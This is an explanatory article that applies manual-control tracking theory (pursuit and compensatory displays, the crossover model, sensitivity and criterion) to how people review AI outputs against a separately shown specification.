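# How people supervise AI outputs against a separately shown reference

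## The task: watching an output against a reference

A person supervising an automatic system compares its output with a standard for what it should have produced, and has to notice when the two differ. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight of AI into monitoring and intervening. They define monitoring similarly, as the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, so it now matters a good deal how well people make this comparison.

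The closest developed theory of this task comes from manual control, the study of how people steer aircraft, vehicles and guns. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, trace the field's first measurements to Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer. In wartime England, he looked for a law connecting the hand movements of a person aiming a gun to the error in aim. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared people who see only how far off target they are with people who see the target and their own position separately. Nearly all of those people were steering something, which AI supervisors usually aren't.

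### Two reviewers and two displays

Suppose a company has an AI system write the program for its shipping charges. A specification lists forty rules, such as free shipping for orders above 50 euros and an extra charge for parcels over 20 kilograms. One reviewer works side by side, with the specification on the left of the screen and the program on the right. Another reviewer of the same program sees only a list of differences from a checking tool ("rule 12: threshold too high by 450 euros"), or just a score (37 of 40 rules met), instead of the two documents.

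Tracking research uses a simpler version of this pair. Jones (2014), in *Measurement and Analysis of Sensory-Motor Performance*, defines a tracking task as one in which a person moves a control to match a continuously varying target as closely as possible. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019), in *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, describe one of the simplest cases. A screen shows a circle and a cross. The circle wanders left and right on its own, and the person uses a stick to keep the cross on it.

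The circle's position is the reference and the cross's position is the output. The error is the reference minus the output, or $e = f_t - x$ in the notation of Mulder and colleagues. The person's stick input is the control command, and whatever lies between the stick and the cross is the controlled element. The difficulty of the task depends on the controlled element. The task is easiest when the cross simply copies the stick's position. It is harder when the stick sets the cross's speed, which McRuer and Krendel treat as an idealised version of keeping a car on its heading. It is harder still when the stick sets the cross's acceleration, as when a pilot turns a spacecraft with its dampers off, because the cross keeps sliding after the stick has returned to the centre.

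A *pursuit display* shows the circle and the cross, and the viewer sees the error too, as the gap between them. A *compensatory display* shows only the error. One mark moves about a fixed line, and its distance from the line is $e$. The side-by-side reviewer has a pursuit display, then, and the reviewer with the list or the score has a compensatory one. (The match is loose in at least one respect, since anyone can see the gap between a circle and a cross at a glance, while finding the gap between forty rules and a long program is most of the work.)

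The compensatory display discards information. The error is 2 centimetres when the circle is 3 centimetres right of centre and the cross is 1 centimetre right, and also when the circle is 1 centimetre left and the cross is 3 centimetres left. A person who sees only the error can't distinguish these situations, or tell whether the error grew because the target jumped or because the output drifted. The score has the same defect. It may fall from 37 to 34 because the AI system rewrote the program badly, or because somebody changed three rules in the specification and the program stayed the same.

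With the reference in view, a person can also act on it directly. *Feedback* means acting on the observed error or output, as when the cross slips left and the person pushes right. *Feedforward* means acting on the reference before any error appears, as when the circle starts to move right and the person moves the stick with it. Someone instructing an AI system uses feedforward when she reads in the specification that all prices include tax and puts that in the prompt before the first draft, rather than waiting to correct wrong prices. With a compensatory display, a person can normally use only feedback.

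The display does not determine how a person uses it. Wasicko, McRuer and Magdaleno (1966), in *Human Pilot Dynamic Response in Single-Loop Systems with Compensatory and Pursuit Displays*, point out that someone with a pursuit display may respond only to the error, the gap between the target and the output, and ignore everything else on the screen. Conversely, if the target moves predictably, a person who sees only the error can work out which part of it comes from the target. A company that puts the specification on the screen therefore can't assume that its reviewer will read it.

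Jones lists a third kind of display, the *preview display*, which also shows where the target will go next. In one of his examples, the person sees 8 seconds of the path ahead. A written specification is closer in this respect to a preview display than to a plain pursuit display, because a reviewer can read all of it before looking at any output.

### Gain, phase and delay

Tracking research uses the terms *gain*, *delay* and *phase* to describe how well someone follows a target. Suppose the circle swings left and right in a sine wave and the cross follows in another. Gain is the width of the cross's swing divided by the width of the circle's, so at a gain of 1 they swing equally far, and at 0.5 the cross goes half as far. Delay is the time by which the cross trails the circle. Phase is that lag expressed as a part of the cycle, in degrees, where 360 degrees is one full swing there and back.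 Experimenters commonly build random-looking targets by adding several sine waves together, as Jones describes, so the same terms apply to those targets too.

Now suppose that a person copies the circle perfectly, at a gain of 1, but 0.2 seconds late. On a slow wave, which takes 10 seconds per cycle, 0.2 seconds comes to about 7 degrees. The gap between circle and cross never exceeds 13 per cent of the circle's furthest distance from the centre. On a fast wave, at one cycle per second, the same 0.2 seconds comes to 72 degrees and the gap reaches 118 per cent. A person who let go of the stick and left the cross in the middle would have done better, with a gap of at most 100 per cent. (For a frequency $f$ and a delay $\tau$, the largest gap is $2\sin(\pi f \tau)$ times the circle's furthest distance from the centre, as long as the delay is under half a cycle.)

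A delay of 0.2 seconds is realistic. McRuer and Krendel recorded a highly trained instructor pilot using a compensatory display. When the stick set the speed of the output, the stick trace was nearly a copy of the error from 0.14 seconds earlier, multiplied by a constant, the pilot's gain. The delay fell to 0.07 seconds with an unstable controlled element, which diverged unless the pilot attended to it constantly, and rose to 0.43 seconds when the stick set the acceleration. McRuer and Krendel measured these delays by sliding one trace over another and matching them by eye, so the second decimal is not very reliable.

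A person with a compensatory display has no reference to copy and can only correct the error. A high gain, meaning a strong correction for a given error, keeps slow errors small but makes fast ones larger. This happens because lags add up around the loop that runs through the person and the controlled element, and once they reach half a cycle, the correction arrives after the error has changed sign and adds to it. McRuer and Krendel show that the output nearly equals the reference at frequencies where the gain around the loop is far above 1, and that feedback has almost no effect where the gain is far below 1. The frequency where the gain is exactly 1 is called the crossover frequency, and the crossover model, the standard account of an operator who sees only the error, is named after it.

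This arithmetic does not directly fit code review, but the point about speed applies to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. A person who needs ten seconds to read a step cannot correct an agent that takes one every second, whichever display she has.

### Operator, monitor, reviewer

An *operator* steers a system. A *monitor* watches while something else, such as an autopilot, steers the system, and has to notice when something goes wrong. A *reviewer of finished outputs* reads the product at her own pace after the work is done, then accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. Both people in the shipping example are reviewers. If the reviewer watched the program scroll past as the AI system wrote it, and had a stop button, she would be a monitor. If she wrote the prompts herself and changed them after every draft, she would be an operator, with the prompt as her control command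 and the AI system as the controlled element.

Operators, monitors and reviewers receive different information, even from the same screen. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, distinguish the operator from the monitor. The operator feels the position and movement of her hand, so she knows which command she gave and can compare it with what the system did. The monitor relies on sight alone. A compensatory display shows her the error and how fast it changes. A pursuit display also shows the reference and the output, so she can form some idea of how the system responds, though she cannot easily tell the autopilot's corrections from the effect of an outside disturbance such as a gust. A reviewer of finished outputs sees no movement, but unlike the other two, she can go back and look again. Because she is not working in real time, delay and phase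 have little meaning for her.

Writers on AI governance divide the roles differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual scheme: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in at exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. "In the loop" here roughly means reviewing finished outputs, whereas in manual control it means operating the controls directly, so findings about one are easily mistaken for findings about the other. Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" for oversight by anyone who can halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm. This includes both someone monitoring a running system and a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report. Their "systemic oversight" is done by people such as developers, who look for drift over many cases.

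Most tracking data come from operators, and Wickens and Kessel knew of only two earlier experiments that had directly compared how well operators and monitors detect failures. The operator data are also lopsided. Wasicko and colleagues noted in 1966 that a great many measurements of how people respond had used compensatory conditions, and they could name just one experimental series that had measured the operator's dynamics with a pursuit display. More than fifty years later, Mulder and colleagues still called the attention to pursuit tracking meagre. Jones reports that most tracking tasks are of the pursuit type, but many tasks in the field he surveys serve as clinical and performance tests, which can score accuracy without any model of how the person produced it. The tracking literature has the least information about people who watch a reference and an output side by side without steering,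 who matter most for AI oversight.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A monitor or reviewer either reports a fault or doesn't, so her responses don't form a continuous signal from which gain and phase can be measured. Reporting a faulty output is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Reporting a fault in a sound output is a false alarm. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in.

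Suppose that three reviewers check the same 300 programs, 100 of them faulty and 200 sound. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 80 | 20 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Trusting | 50 | 50 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Sharp-eyed | 80 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 |

*Sensitivity* is how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones. The usual measure is $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the wary reviewer, $d'$ is 0.84 plus 0.67, or about 1.5. The *criterion* is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a fault. The wary and the trusting reviewer have the same sensitivity and differ only in criterion. The wary one catches 30 more faults but also raises 37 more false alarms. The sharp-eyed reviewer catches as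 many faults as the wary one with a fifth of the false alarms, which requires higher sensitivity.

The distinction matters for any comparison of displays, because people who catch more faults with the specification in view may have become better at seeing faults or just more suspicious. Researchers can't tell which if they count hits but not false alarms. False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. With 10 faulty programs in 1,000, the wary reviewer would catch 8 and raise about 250 false alarms, so she would have good reason to start requiring more evidence, even though she would then miss more faults. On a running display, a monitor who waits sees more evidence but reports later, which is why Wickens and Kessel recorded the speed of detection as well as its accuracy.

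The criterion depends partly on discretion, not only on perception. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider supplies minimum selection rates for minority groups. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. That indicates unfairness by the provider's standard, although inviting one more woman would have removed the gap. The provider sets the reference, but the person overseeing the system, or a supervisor, often decides whether to treat the gap as a fault.

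### The kinds of evidence

Models of operators can show which limits come from human delay and which come from the display, and they predict performance in untested arrangements. However, they assume that the person is controlling the system, and only some of their parts still apply when the person is just watching. Models of monitors don't make that assumption, but far fewer measurements support them. Tracking experiments directly measure whether people follow a reference more closely when it is shown separately. Following a reference closely is a different skill from noticing a fault, so a better tracking score is at most weak evidence that a separate reference would help a reviewer.

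Detection experiments are closer to this task. The experimenter changes the controlled element without warning and records who notices and how soon. The same person can serve as operator in one session and as monitor in another. These experiments tend to be small (Wickens and Kessel had five subjects), and failures occur far more often than a real supervisor would see. Experiments on long watches include hours of waiting and automation that nearly always works, but what participants watch is often very simple.

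Studies of people checking AI outputs use the right material, but errors are less clear-cut than in laboratory tasks because someone first has to decide what counts as a fault in a text or program. Field records, such as accident investigations and operating logs, cover supervisors who face real stakes and real boredom. But these records rarely include a comparison group, and they under-record faults that nobody noticed and that did no visible harm.

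## A model of the operator who sees only the error

In a 1930 report for the Aeronautical Research Committee, Crowley and Skan called a mathematical treatment of piloted flight almost impossible, because a pilot would change his control rules from one machine to the next, perhaps without noticing, and there were too many possible rules for a general analysis. McRuer and Krendel, who quote this passage, agree that pilots change their rules. But pilots do so in a regular way, so that pilot and aircraft together behave much the same from one aircraft to the next. The crossover model describes this joint behaviour with two numbers, a crossover frequency and a delay.

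### The linear part and the remnant

The mathematics of feedback works best for linear systems, in which twice the error produces twice the response. People aren't linear, so Tustin split what he measured into two parts. The *describing function* is the linear part of a person's response, given as a gain and a phase at each frequency. The *remnant* is the rest of the person's hand movement. A model with both parts is called quasi-linear.

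Using a target built from a few sine waves makes it practical to separate the linear response from the remnant. A linear system that receives waves at 1 and 2 radians per second (rad/s) will move only at those two frequencies. (One cycle per second is $2\pi$, or about 6.3, rad/s.) If the stick also moves at 1.4 rad/s, that movement belongs to the remnant. The remnant may come from an unsteady hand, a gain that varies during the run, or jerky stick movements.

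A describing function holds only for the situation in which someone measured it, so a new target or controlled element calls for a new measurement. The measurement can also mislead, because the person's hand movements both respond to the error and change it. When the remnant is large compared with the effect of the target, most of the error on the screen is the person's own unsteadiness, passed through the controlled element. The usual calculation then gives minus one divided by the controlled element, which describes the machine, not the person. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in the field.

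### How the operator adapts to the controlled element

Engineers write each component of a loop as a multiplier that depends on the frequency $\omega$. Integration, or adding up over time, is division by $j\omega$, where $j$ is the square root of minus one. It divides the gain by $\omega$ and adds a lag of 90 degrees. Taking the rate of change is multiplication by $j\omega$, which multiplies the gain by $\omega$ and puts the response 90 degrees ahead. A delay of $\tau$ seconds is $e^{-j\omega\tau}$, which doesn't change the gain but adds a lag of $\omega\tau$ radians. Engineers multiply components in series, so the whole loop is $L = Y_p Y_c$, the person times the controlled element.

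When the stick sets the speed of the output, the controlled element is an integrator, $K_c/(j\omega)$. In this condition, the instructor pilot's stick movements nearly copied the error, and the pilot acted as a gain with a delay, $K_p e^{-j\omega\tau}$.

When the output copies the stick, this way of responding would fail because the gain around the loop would be the same at every frequency. A gain above 1 would make the loop unstable, since it would still be above 1 at the frequency where the delay amounts to half a cycle. A gain below 1 would leave even very slow errors largely uncorrected. McRuer and Krendel found little resemblance between stick and error in this condition, for which they used a different and relatively untrained person. The stick followed the accumulated error from 0.18 seconds earlier, so the person kept moving it for as long as an error remained, and moved it faster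 when the error was larger. Responding to accumulated error in this way is a lag, which smooths out fast errors.

When the stick sets the acceleration, a plain gain fails for another reason. The controlled element integrates twice, so it lags by 180 degrees before the person adds any delay. The instructor pilot added a lead here by responding to the speed of the error. An operator who does this starts braking while the cross is still on the wrong side of the circle, because it is approaching fast.

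| The stick sets | Controlled element $Y_c$ | Operator $Y_p$ | The operator responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | $K_c$ | $K_p e^{-j\omega\tau}/(j\omega)$ | Accumulated error |
| Speed | $K_c/(j\omega)$ | $K_p e^{-j\omega\tau}$ | Size of the error |
| Acceleration | $K_c/(j\omega)^2$ | $K_p\, j\omega\, e^{-j\omega\tau}$ | Speed of the error |

Multiplying operator and controlled element gives the same result in every row:

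$$L(j\omega) = \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega}$$

This is the crossover model. Here $\omega_c$ is $K_p K_c$, the operator's gain times the controlled element's gain. The gain around the loop is $\omega_c/\omega$, so it equals 1 at $\omega = \omega_c$, the crossover frequency. The effective time delay $\tau$ combines the time that perception, nerves and muscles take.

McRuer and Krendel arrived at this form by comparing six controlled elements. Four fitted it directly. One of these lay between speed and acceleration control, because the output took about a third of a second to pick up speed after a stick movement. The instructor pilot supplied about enough lead to cancel that lag. The other two elements were unstable, and the form holds for them only at frequencies well above the rate at which the output diverges.

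If the controlled element becomes twice as sensitive, the operator halves his own gain and the crossover frequency $\omega_c$ does not change. McRuer and Krendel use such regularities to derive rules for predicting behaviour with an untried controlled element. The operator adopts a simple form of response (lag, gain or lead) that keeps the loop stable over a wide range of gains, makes the loop's gain large for slow errors, and makes it fall in inverse proportion to frequency around $\omega_c$.

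### The measurements

The standard data come from experiments that McRuer and colleagues published in 1965. Their operators used a small side stick to follow random-looking targets made of ten sine waves. The controlled elements ranged widely, since the aim was to draw out every kind of adaptation. McRuer and Krendel give these fits for a target with a *bandwidth* of 2.5 rad/s, meaning that it contains hardly any movement faster than that:

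| Controlled element | $\omega_c$ (rad/s) | $\tau$ (s) |
|---|---|---|
| The stick sets the speed | 4.75 | 0.18 |
| Unstable, diverging | 4.9 | 0.13 |
| The stick sets the acceleration | 3.25 | 0.33 |

An operator who has to generate lead, which means responding to the speed of the error, is slower and settles for a lower crossover frequency. The delays rank in the same order as the instructor pilot's, though his rougher values differ from these by up to a factor of two.

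The crossover frequency barely depends on how fast the target moves. Tohidi and Yildiz (2020), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, fitted a line to the older measurements for speed control and obtained $\omega_c = 4.3 + 0.14\,\omega_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the target's bandwidth. As the bandwidth increases from 1 to 4 rad/s, the crossover frequency rises only from about 4.4 to 4.9 rad/s. The delay changes much more, shrinking by about 0.08 seconds for each additional rad/s of bandwidth. McRuer and Krendel attribute this mainly to operators tensing their muscles. When the target hardly moves, the delay is long enough to bring the loop to the verge of oscillation, and the operator's small corrections keep circulating through it.

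These operators were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention, so the figures show people near their best.

In *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, Jackson (1967) tested the model with a circuit that continuously adjusted $\omega_c$ and $\tau$ while a person tracked. Both numbers changed significantly with training and with the target's bandwidth. They also varied between people, and between speed and acceleration control. But the crossover model still described the loop nearly as well as the best linear model with constant properties. Most of the misfit was therefore remnant or drift, and little of it came from having only two parameters. However, Jackson's averages cover only three people.

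Results from different laboratories agree closely near the crossover frequency and less well away from it. One pilot's describing function can vary a good deal from run to run at low frequencies but hardly varies near the crossover. Pilots also depart from the model at low frequencies in consistent individual ways, which McRuer and Krendel regard as personal style. When the controlled element is unstable, even this variation nearly disappears. Operators apparently behave alike where any other behaviour would result in poor control. The model therefore describes what steering requires better than it describes what people do when they have a choice.

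In the "critical task", the experimenter makes an unstable controlled element diverge faster and faster until the person loses control. Near the end, whether the person keeps control depends only on their delay in responding, so the point of failure measures that delay. Researchers have used this task to study the effects of alcohol, other drugs, heat, noise, fatigue and enforced bed rest.

### A worked example

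Take $\omega_c = 4.3$ rad/s, the starting point of Tohidi and Yildiz's line, and $\tau = 0.14$ seconds, the instructor pilot's delay with speed control. (The numbers come from different measurements, so the pair does not describe any real person.)

At the crossover frequency, the integration contributes a lag of 90 degrees and the delay contributes $4.3 \times 0.14 = 0.60$ radians, or about 35 degrees. The total is about 55 degrees short of 180, the lag at which corrections begin to add to the error. This difference is the *phase margin*. An operator who corrects more strongly raises $\omega_c$ and reduces the margin, which reaches zero when $\omega_c\tau = \pi/2$. For a delay of 0.14 seconds, this happens at $\omega_c = 11.2$ rad/s. Above that frequency, the cross swings more and more widely even if the circle stands still.

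The size of the error relative to the reference is $1/|1+L|$. For the operator in the example it comes to:

| Frequency of the reference (rad/s) | Seconds per cycle | Gain around the loop | Error relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.50 |
| 8.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.78 |

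An operator who never touched the stick would have an error of 1.00 in every row. The skilled operator removes about three quarters of the error when the movement is slow, with a six-second cycle. From about 4 rad/s, steering produces slightly more error than doing nothing, and for still faster movements it produces much more. These figures exclude the remnant, which adds error at every speed.

Trying harder doesn't help with the fast movements. If the operator doubles the gain, $\omega_c$ becomes 8.6 rad/s and the error at 1 rad/s falls by half, to 0.12. But the phase margin shrinks to about 21 degrees, and the error at 8.6 rad/s grows to 2.7 times the reference. Experienced operators seem to know this, since they lower their gain when the target's bandwidth comes close to the crossover frequency. McRuer and Krendel call this *crossover regression* and say it begins when the bandwidth reaches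 about 80 per cent of the crossover frequency the operator has with a very slow target.

For slow references there is a handy approximation. Well below the crossover frequency, the relative error is about $\omega/\omega_c$. If the target is equally strong at all frequencies up to $\omega_i$ and contains nothing faster, averaging the square of this gives the "one-third law":

$$\frac{\text{mean square error}}{\text{mean square reference}} \approx \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\omega_i}{\omega_c}\right)^2$$

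The typical (root mean square) error in the example is 13 per cent of the reference when the reference has a bandwidth of 1 rad/s, and 27 per cent when the bandwidth is 2 rad/s. So an experimenter can learn a fair amount about a steering operator's gain from an error display if they also know how fast the reference moves, since a large error with a fast reference may be the best anyone can do.

### Extended and precision models

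The crossover model fits the gain better than the phase. At low frequencies, measured operators lag more than a delay can account for. The *extended crossover model* adds a third number, $\alpha$, for this extra lag:

$$L(j\omega) = \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-j(\omega\tau + \alpha/\omega)}}{j\omega}$$

In the speed-control data above, $\alpha$ was 0.11 rad/s, which adds about 32 degrees of lag at 0.2 rad/s but only about 1 degree at the crossover frequency. The gain around the loop at 0.2 rad/s is over 20, so the extra lag does little harm there. The lag matters mostly for controlled elements that become unstable when the operator's gain is either too low or too high.

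The *precision model* describes the person alone, over a wider range of frequencies:

$$Y_p = K_p\, e^{-j\omega\tau}\; \frac{T_L j\omega + 1}{T_I j\omega + 1}\; \frac{T_K j\omega + 1}{T_K' j\omega + 1}\; \frac{1}{(T_{N} j\omega + 1)\left[\left(\frac{j\omega}{\omega_N}\right)^2 + \frac{2\zeta_N}{\omega_N} j\omega + 1\right]}$$

The first fraction contains the lead and lag that the operator adjusts to suit the controlled element. The second replaces $\alpha$ and produces the extra lag at low frequencies. The third represents the arm and its muscles, which respond slowly and can oscillate slightly at high frequencies. Here $\tau$ is only the pure delay, whereas the $\tau$ of the crossover model also includes the muscles' slow response.

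The more detailed model needs nine parameters instead of two. The extra detail helps when the arm matters, for instance when an engineer wants to know whether friction in the controls could lead a pilot into oscillations. The simpler model is usually enough for predicting how well someone follows a target.

People can respond to the acceleration of an error, but they find it extremely difficult and can't keep it up for long, so McRuer and Krendel deliberately leave this ability out of the precision model. Some behaviour also can't be captured by any describing function. With acceleration control, for example, operators give the stick separate pushes one way and then the other, so it spends more time on either side of the centre than in the middle. The linear part of the model averages these pushes into a smooth response, and the remnant contains the rest.

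### Recent tests of the limits

In *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach*, Lu (2018) studied how far a controlled element can change before the operator's behaviour changes measurably. The controlled element was the pitch response of a small business jet, a Cessna Citation I. Lu strengthened or weakened the response around one frequency and looked at tracking performance, stick activity and the parameters of the operator's describing function. People flew some of these variants in a simulator. Lu used their data to tune a simulated operator, ran it with 505 controlled elements, and drew boundaries within which the measures changed by less than a set amount.

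The boundaries are shaped like an hourglass, narrowest at 3 rad/s, in the crossover region, and much wider at higher and lower frequencies. This is what one would expect from the crossover model, since stability and accuracy depend mostly on what happens near the crossover. But it is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the boundaries came from a simulated operator built on the same theory. Lu checked the finished boundaries with people only for changes at 1 rad/s. In that check, the predictions matched well where the response was strengthened and needed small corrections where it was weakened.

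A side result is more relevant to supervision. Lu also asked the participants whether they noticed the changes, but dropped these ratings because they were inaccurate and inconsistent from person to person. The operators were steering at the time, so they had more information than someone who only watches. An operator's steering may therefore reveal a change in the machine better than her own report does, although Lu's study was not designed to settle that.

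Tohidi and Yildiz addressed a different limit, the assumption that the controlled element stays constant. Their simulated operator keeps adjusting its own response until operator and controlled element together behave like the crossover model again. They compared it with eleven students, who used a joystick and an error-only display on a laptop. The gain and response speed of the controlled element changed by half after 70 seconds, either suddenly or gradually. At almost every moment, the output under the simulated operator was between the lowest and highest of the students' outputs. A later section covers how real operators get through such changes.

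Their statistical test is less convincing. For each student they averaged the difference between the two outputs over the whole run, and the group's mean difference did not differ detectably from zero in any of six conditions. But the outputs swing to both sides of zero, so positive and negative differences cancel, and a simulated operator with completely wrong timing could also pass. The parameters are also an odd pair, combining a crossover frequency of 4.5 rad/s from the older measurements with the students' own mean delay of 0.3 seconds, which leaves a phase margin of only 13 degrees.

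### When the model applies

The crossover model has no term for feedforward, so it applies only when the display shows just the error and the operator cannot predict the reference.

The operator must also be practised and attentive, and conditions must be steady. When a task does not require constant attention, people tend to ignore errors below a certain size, which lowers the crossover frequency below the value the rules predict. Many people who supervise automation have divided attention, and small deviations seem harmless to them, so the published values of $\omega_c$ and $\tau$ are too optimistic for them even while they are steering.

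Finally, the model applies only when the person is steering. Someone who only monitors the output does not close the loop, so she has no crossover frequency or phase margin, and the task does not force her into the regular behaviour that makes operators so predictable. She may check the screen constantly or hardly at all, and the output will be the same until she intervenes. The model can't predict whether she will notice a fault.

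How the output follows the reference depends on $L$, the product of controller and controlled element. If the controlled element loses half its gain and an adaptive autopilot doubles its own gain to compensate, $L$ stays the same, and so do the output and the error for the same reference. A monitor would see no difference on either a compensatory or a pursuit display. The change would show up in the control command, which is now twice as large. A reviewer who reads only an AI agent's finished program is in a similar position if the agent needed twenty attempts at one step and one attempt at each of the others. She would have to look at the log to find out which step took twenty attempts.

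## What seeing the reference separately adds: models of pursuit control

An operator with a compensatory display can do little except correct the error. A pursuit display shows both the circle and the cross, so the operator can keep them together in several ways. This freedom makes the display useful, but it also makes the operator much harder to model, because different strategies can produce identical stick movements.

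### Four advantages

Mulder and colleagues list four advantages of a pursuit display. First, operators can see the effect of their own inputs. If they push the stick left, the cross usually goes left, though this depends on the controlled element. On a compensatory display, the single mark also moves with the target, so it may go right while the operator is pushing left.

Second, operators can learn how the controlled element responds by trying a push and watching how the cross moves. They also see the cross's speed directly, whereas the speed of the error combines the movements of the cross and the circle. This helps most with acceleration control.

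Third, they can learn the reference's pattern. A reference that follows one sine wave, or the sum of a few, soon becomes predictable. Some skilled operators even remember stretches of a random-looking reference. To prevent this, experimenters often prepare several versions of the reference, in which the same waves start at different points in their cycles.

Fourth, operators can anticipate the reference's movement, so they can use feedforward as well as feedback.

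Mulder and colleagues had operators in mind, and not all of this applies to a monitor. A monitor has no stick, so she makes no inputs whose effects she could see. She can learn something about the controlled element by watching, but she can't test it with an input when she is unsure. The other two advantages don't require a stick. Someone who knows how the reference moves has an idea of what the output should do next, and a reviewer who has read the rules for shipping charges knows what to look for in the program before she opens it.

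### Three stages of skill

In 1960, Krendel and McRuer arranged these ways of controlling into a hierarchy, the Successive Organisation of Perception. In the *compensatory* stage, a person responds only to the error. In the *pursuit* stage, the person also uses the reference and the output as separate signals. In the *precognitive* stage, the person knows the pattern well enough to make the right movement without waiting for feedback, like a driver who backs into the same garage every evening. Van der El, Pool and colleagues warn in *Effects of Target Trajectory Bandwidth on Manual Control Behavior* (2020) that operators will control precognitively whenever a target contains too few sine waves to look random.

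Practice moves people up the hierarchy, but the task limits how far they can go. Mulder and colleagues name the display, the controlled element, and the shape and speed of the reference as the main influences. Even an excellent pilot will stay in the first stage if the display shows only the error and the target is unpredictable.

People may also move down from pursuit to compensatory behaviour. According to the theory, as Wasicko and colleagues report it, operators do this under stress, so they would stop using the reference just when the task becomes hard. Wasicko and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and their experiments varied the display, the target and the controlled element but not stress. It is plausible that a reviewer close to a deadline would similarly work through the checking tool's list of differences and never open the specification, but a hypothesis about steering is not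 evidence that reviewers do this.

### Three channels, of which only two can be measured

A person with a pursuit display can respond to the reference, the output and the error. Mulder and colleagues write the stick movement as the sum of these responses:

$$U = Y_t F + Y_e E - Y_x X + N$$

Here $U$ is the stick movement, $F$ the reference, $E$ the error and $X$ the output, all at a given frequency. Each $Y$ is a describing function, and $N$ is the remnant. The minus sign means the person pushes against the output.

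Nobody has to use all three channels. Wasicko and colleagues list six possible combinations, ranging from the error alone to the reference alone. (They leave out the output alone, since a person who responded only to the cross would never follow the circle.)

It would be useful to measure $Y_t$, $Y_e$ and $Y_x$ and see which channels a person uses. This is impossible because the error is the difference between the other two signals. Replacing $E$ by $F - X$ gives

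$$U = (Y_t + Y_e)F - (Y_x + Y_e)X + N$$

The error has disappeared from the equation, and the response to it has become part of the other two terms. A researcher who fits responses to the reference and the output therefore measures two sums. Eliminating the output or the reference instead has a similar result:

| Channels in the fit | First measured response | Second measured response |
|---|---|---|
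| Reference and output | Reference: $Y_t + Y_e$ | Output: $Y_x + Y_e$ |
| Reference and error | Reference: $Y_t - Y_x$ | Error: $Y_e + Y_x$ |
| Error and output | Error: $Y_e + Y_t$ | Output: $Y_x - Y_t$ |

If the person's response is linear, all three fits reproduce the stick movements equally well.

Suppose Anna looks only at the gap between circle and cross and moves the stick by twice the gap, so $U = 2E$. Ben ignores the gap and moves the stick by twice the circle's distance from the centre minus twice the cross's distance, so $U = 2F - 2X$. Anna and Ben will make identical stick movements with every target. A fit with reference and output gives Anna a response of 2 to the reference, although she never used it separately. A fit with reference and error gives Ben no response to the reference, although he did use it separately.

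Even two channels are hard to measure. If only the target drives the loop, then apart from the remnant, the output at each frequency is a fixed multiple of the reference, which gives one equation for two unknown responses. Researchers solve this by adding a disturbance, a second random-looking signal that moves the cross and contains different frequencies from the target. But the operator then has to counteract the disturbance as well as follow the target, which is not quite the task the researchers wanted to study. Mulder and colleagues describe simulations in which a strong disturbance weakens the feedforward response it was meant to help measure.

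The remnant can also look like feedforward where there is none, or hide feedforward that is there. Drop, Pool and colleagues, in *Objective model selection for identifying the human feedforward response in manual control*, give this as one reason researchers know so little about human feedforward. It is hard to show with common methods whether a person uses it at all.

Tracking scores contain less information than stick movements, so they are an even poorer guide to strategy. Wasicko and colleagues divide the mean square error into one part from the target and one from the remnant. If a new display reduced one part and increased the other by the same amount, the score would stay the same even though the person was behaving differently. A score could also improve only because the person moved the stick more steadily, without any change in strategy.

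With a delay of 0.14 seconds, an operator who follows the crossover model can't reduce the error at 1 rad/s below about 9 per cent of the reference before the loop becomes unstable. An operator who scores better than this must be using something besides feedback on the error. That could be the circle's current movement or a memory of the target, but the score doesn't show which.

The same problem affects studies of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has the specification, the program and the checking tool's list in front of her and catches 80 of 100 faults. She may have compared the program with the specification, or she may have just followed the list. An experimenter here has an option that tracking researchers lack, because the tool can make mistakes and its list isn't always the exact difference between specification and program. The experimenter could plant faults that the tool misses and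 that look reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the specification, such as free shipping above 60 euros instead of 50. A reviewer who relies on the list will miss them.

### The ideal feedforward and its limit

To see how much the reference could help, take the fit with reference and error, which amounts to setting $Y_x$ to zero. Leaving out the remnant, the output is $X = Y_c(Y_t F + Y_e E)$, where $Y_c$ is the controlled element. Since $E = F - X$, collecting the terms gives

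$$\frac{E}{F} = \frac{1 - Y_c Y_t}{1 + Y_c Y_e}$$

The denominator describes the feedback loop and has the same form as $1 + L$ in the crossover model. The numerator contains the effect of feedforward. Without feedforward it equals 1, and the formula reduces to the one for a compensatory display. The error disappears entirely when

$$Y_t = \frac{1}{Y_c}$$

so the ideal feedforward is the inverse of the controlled element. When the stick sets the position, it should copy the circle's movement, suitably scaled. When the stick sets the speed, it should follow the circle's speed, and when it sets the acceleration, it should follow the circle's acceleration. The last is a lot to ask, given how hard operators find it to respond to acceleration.

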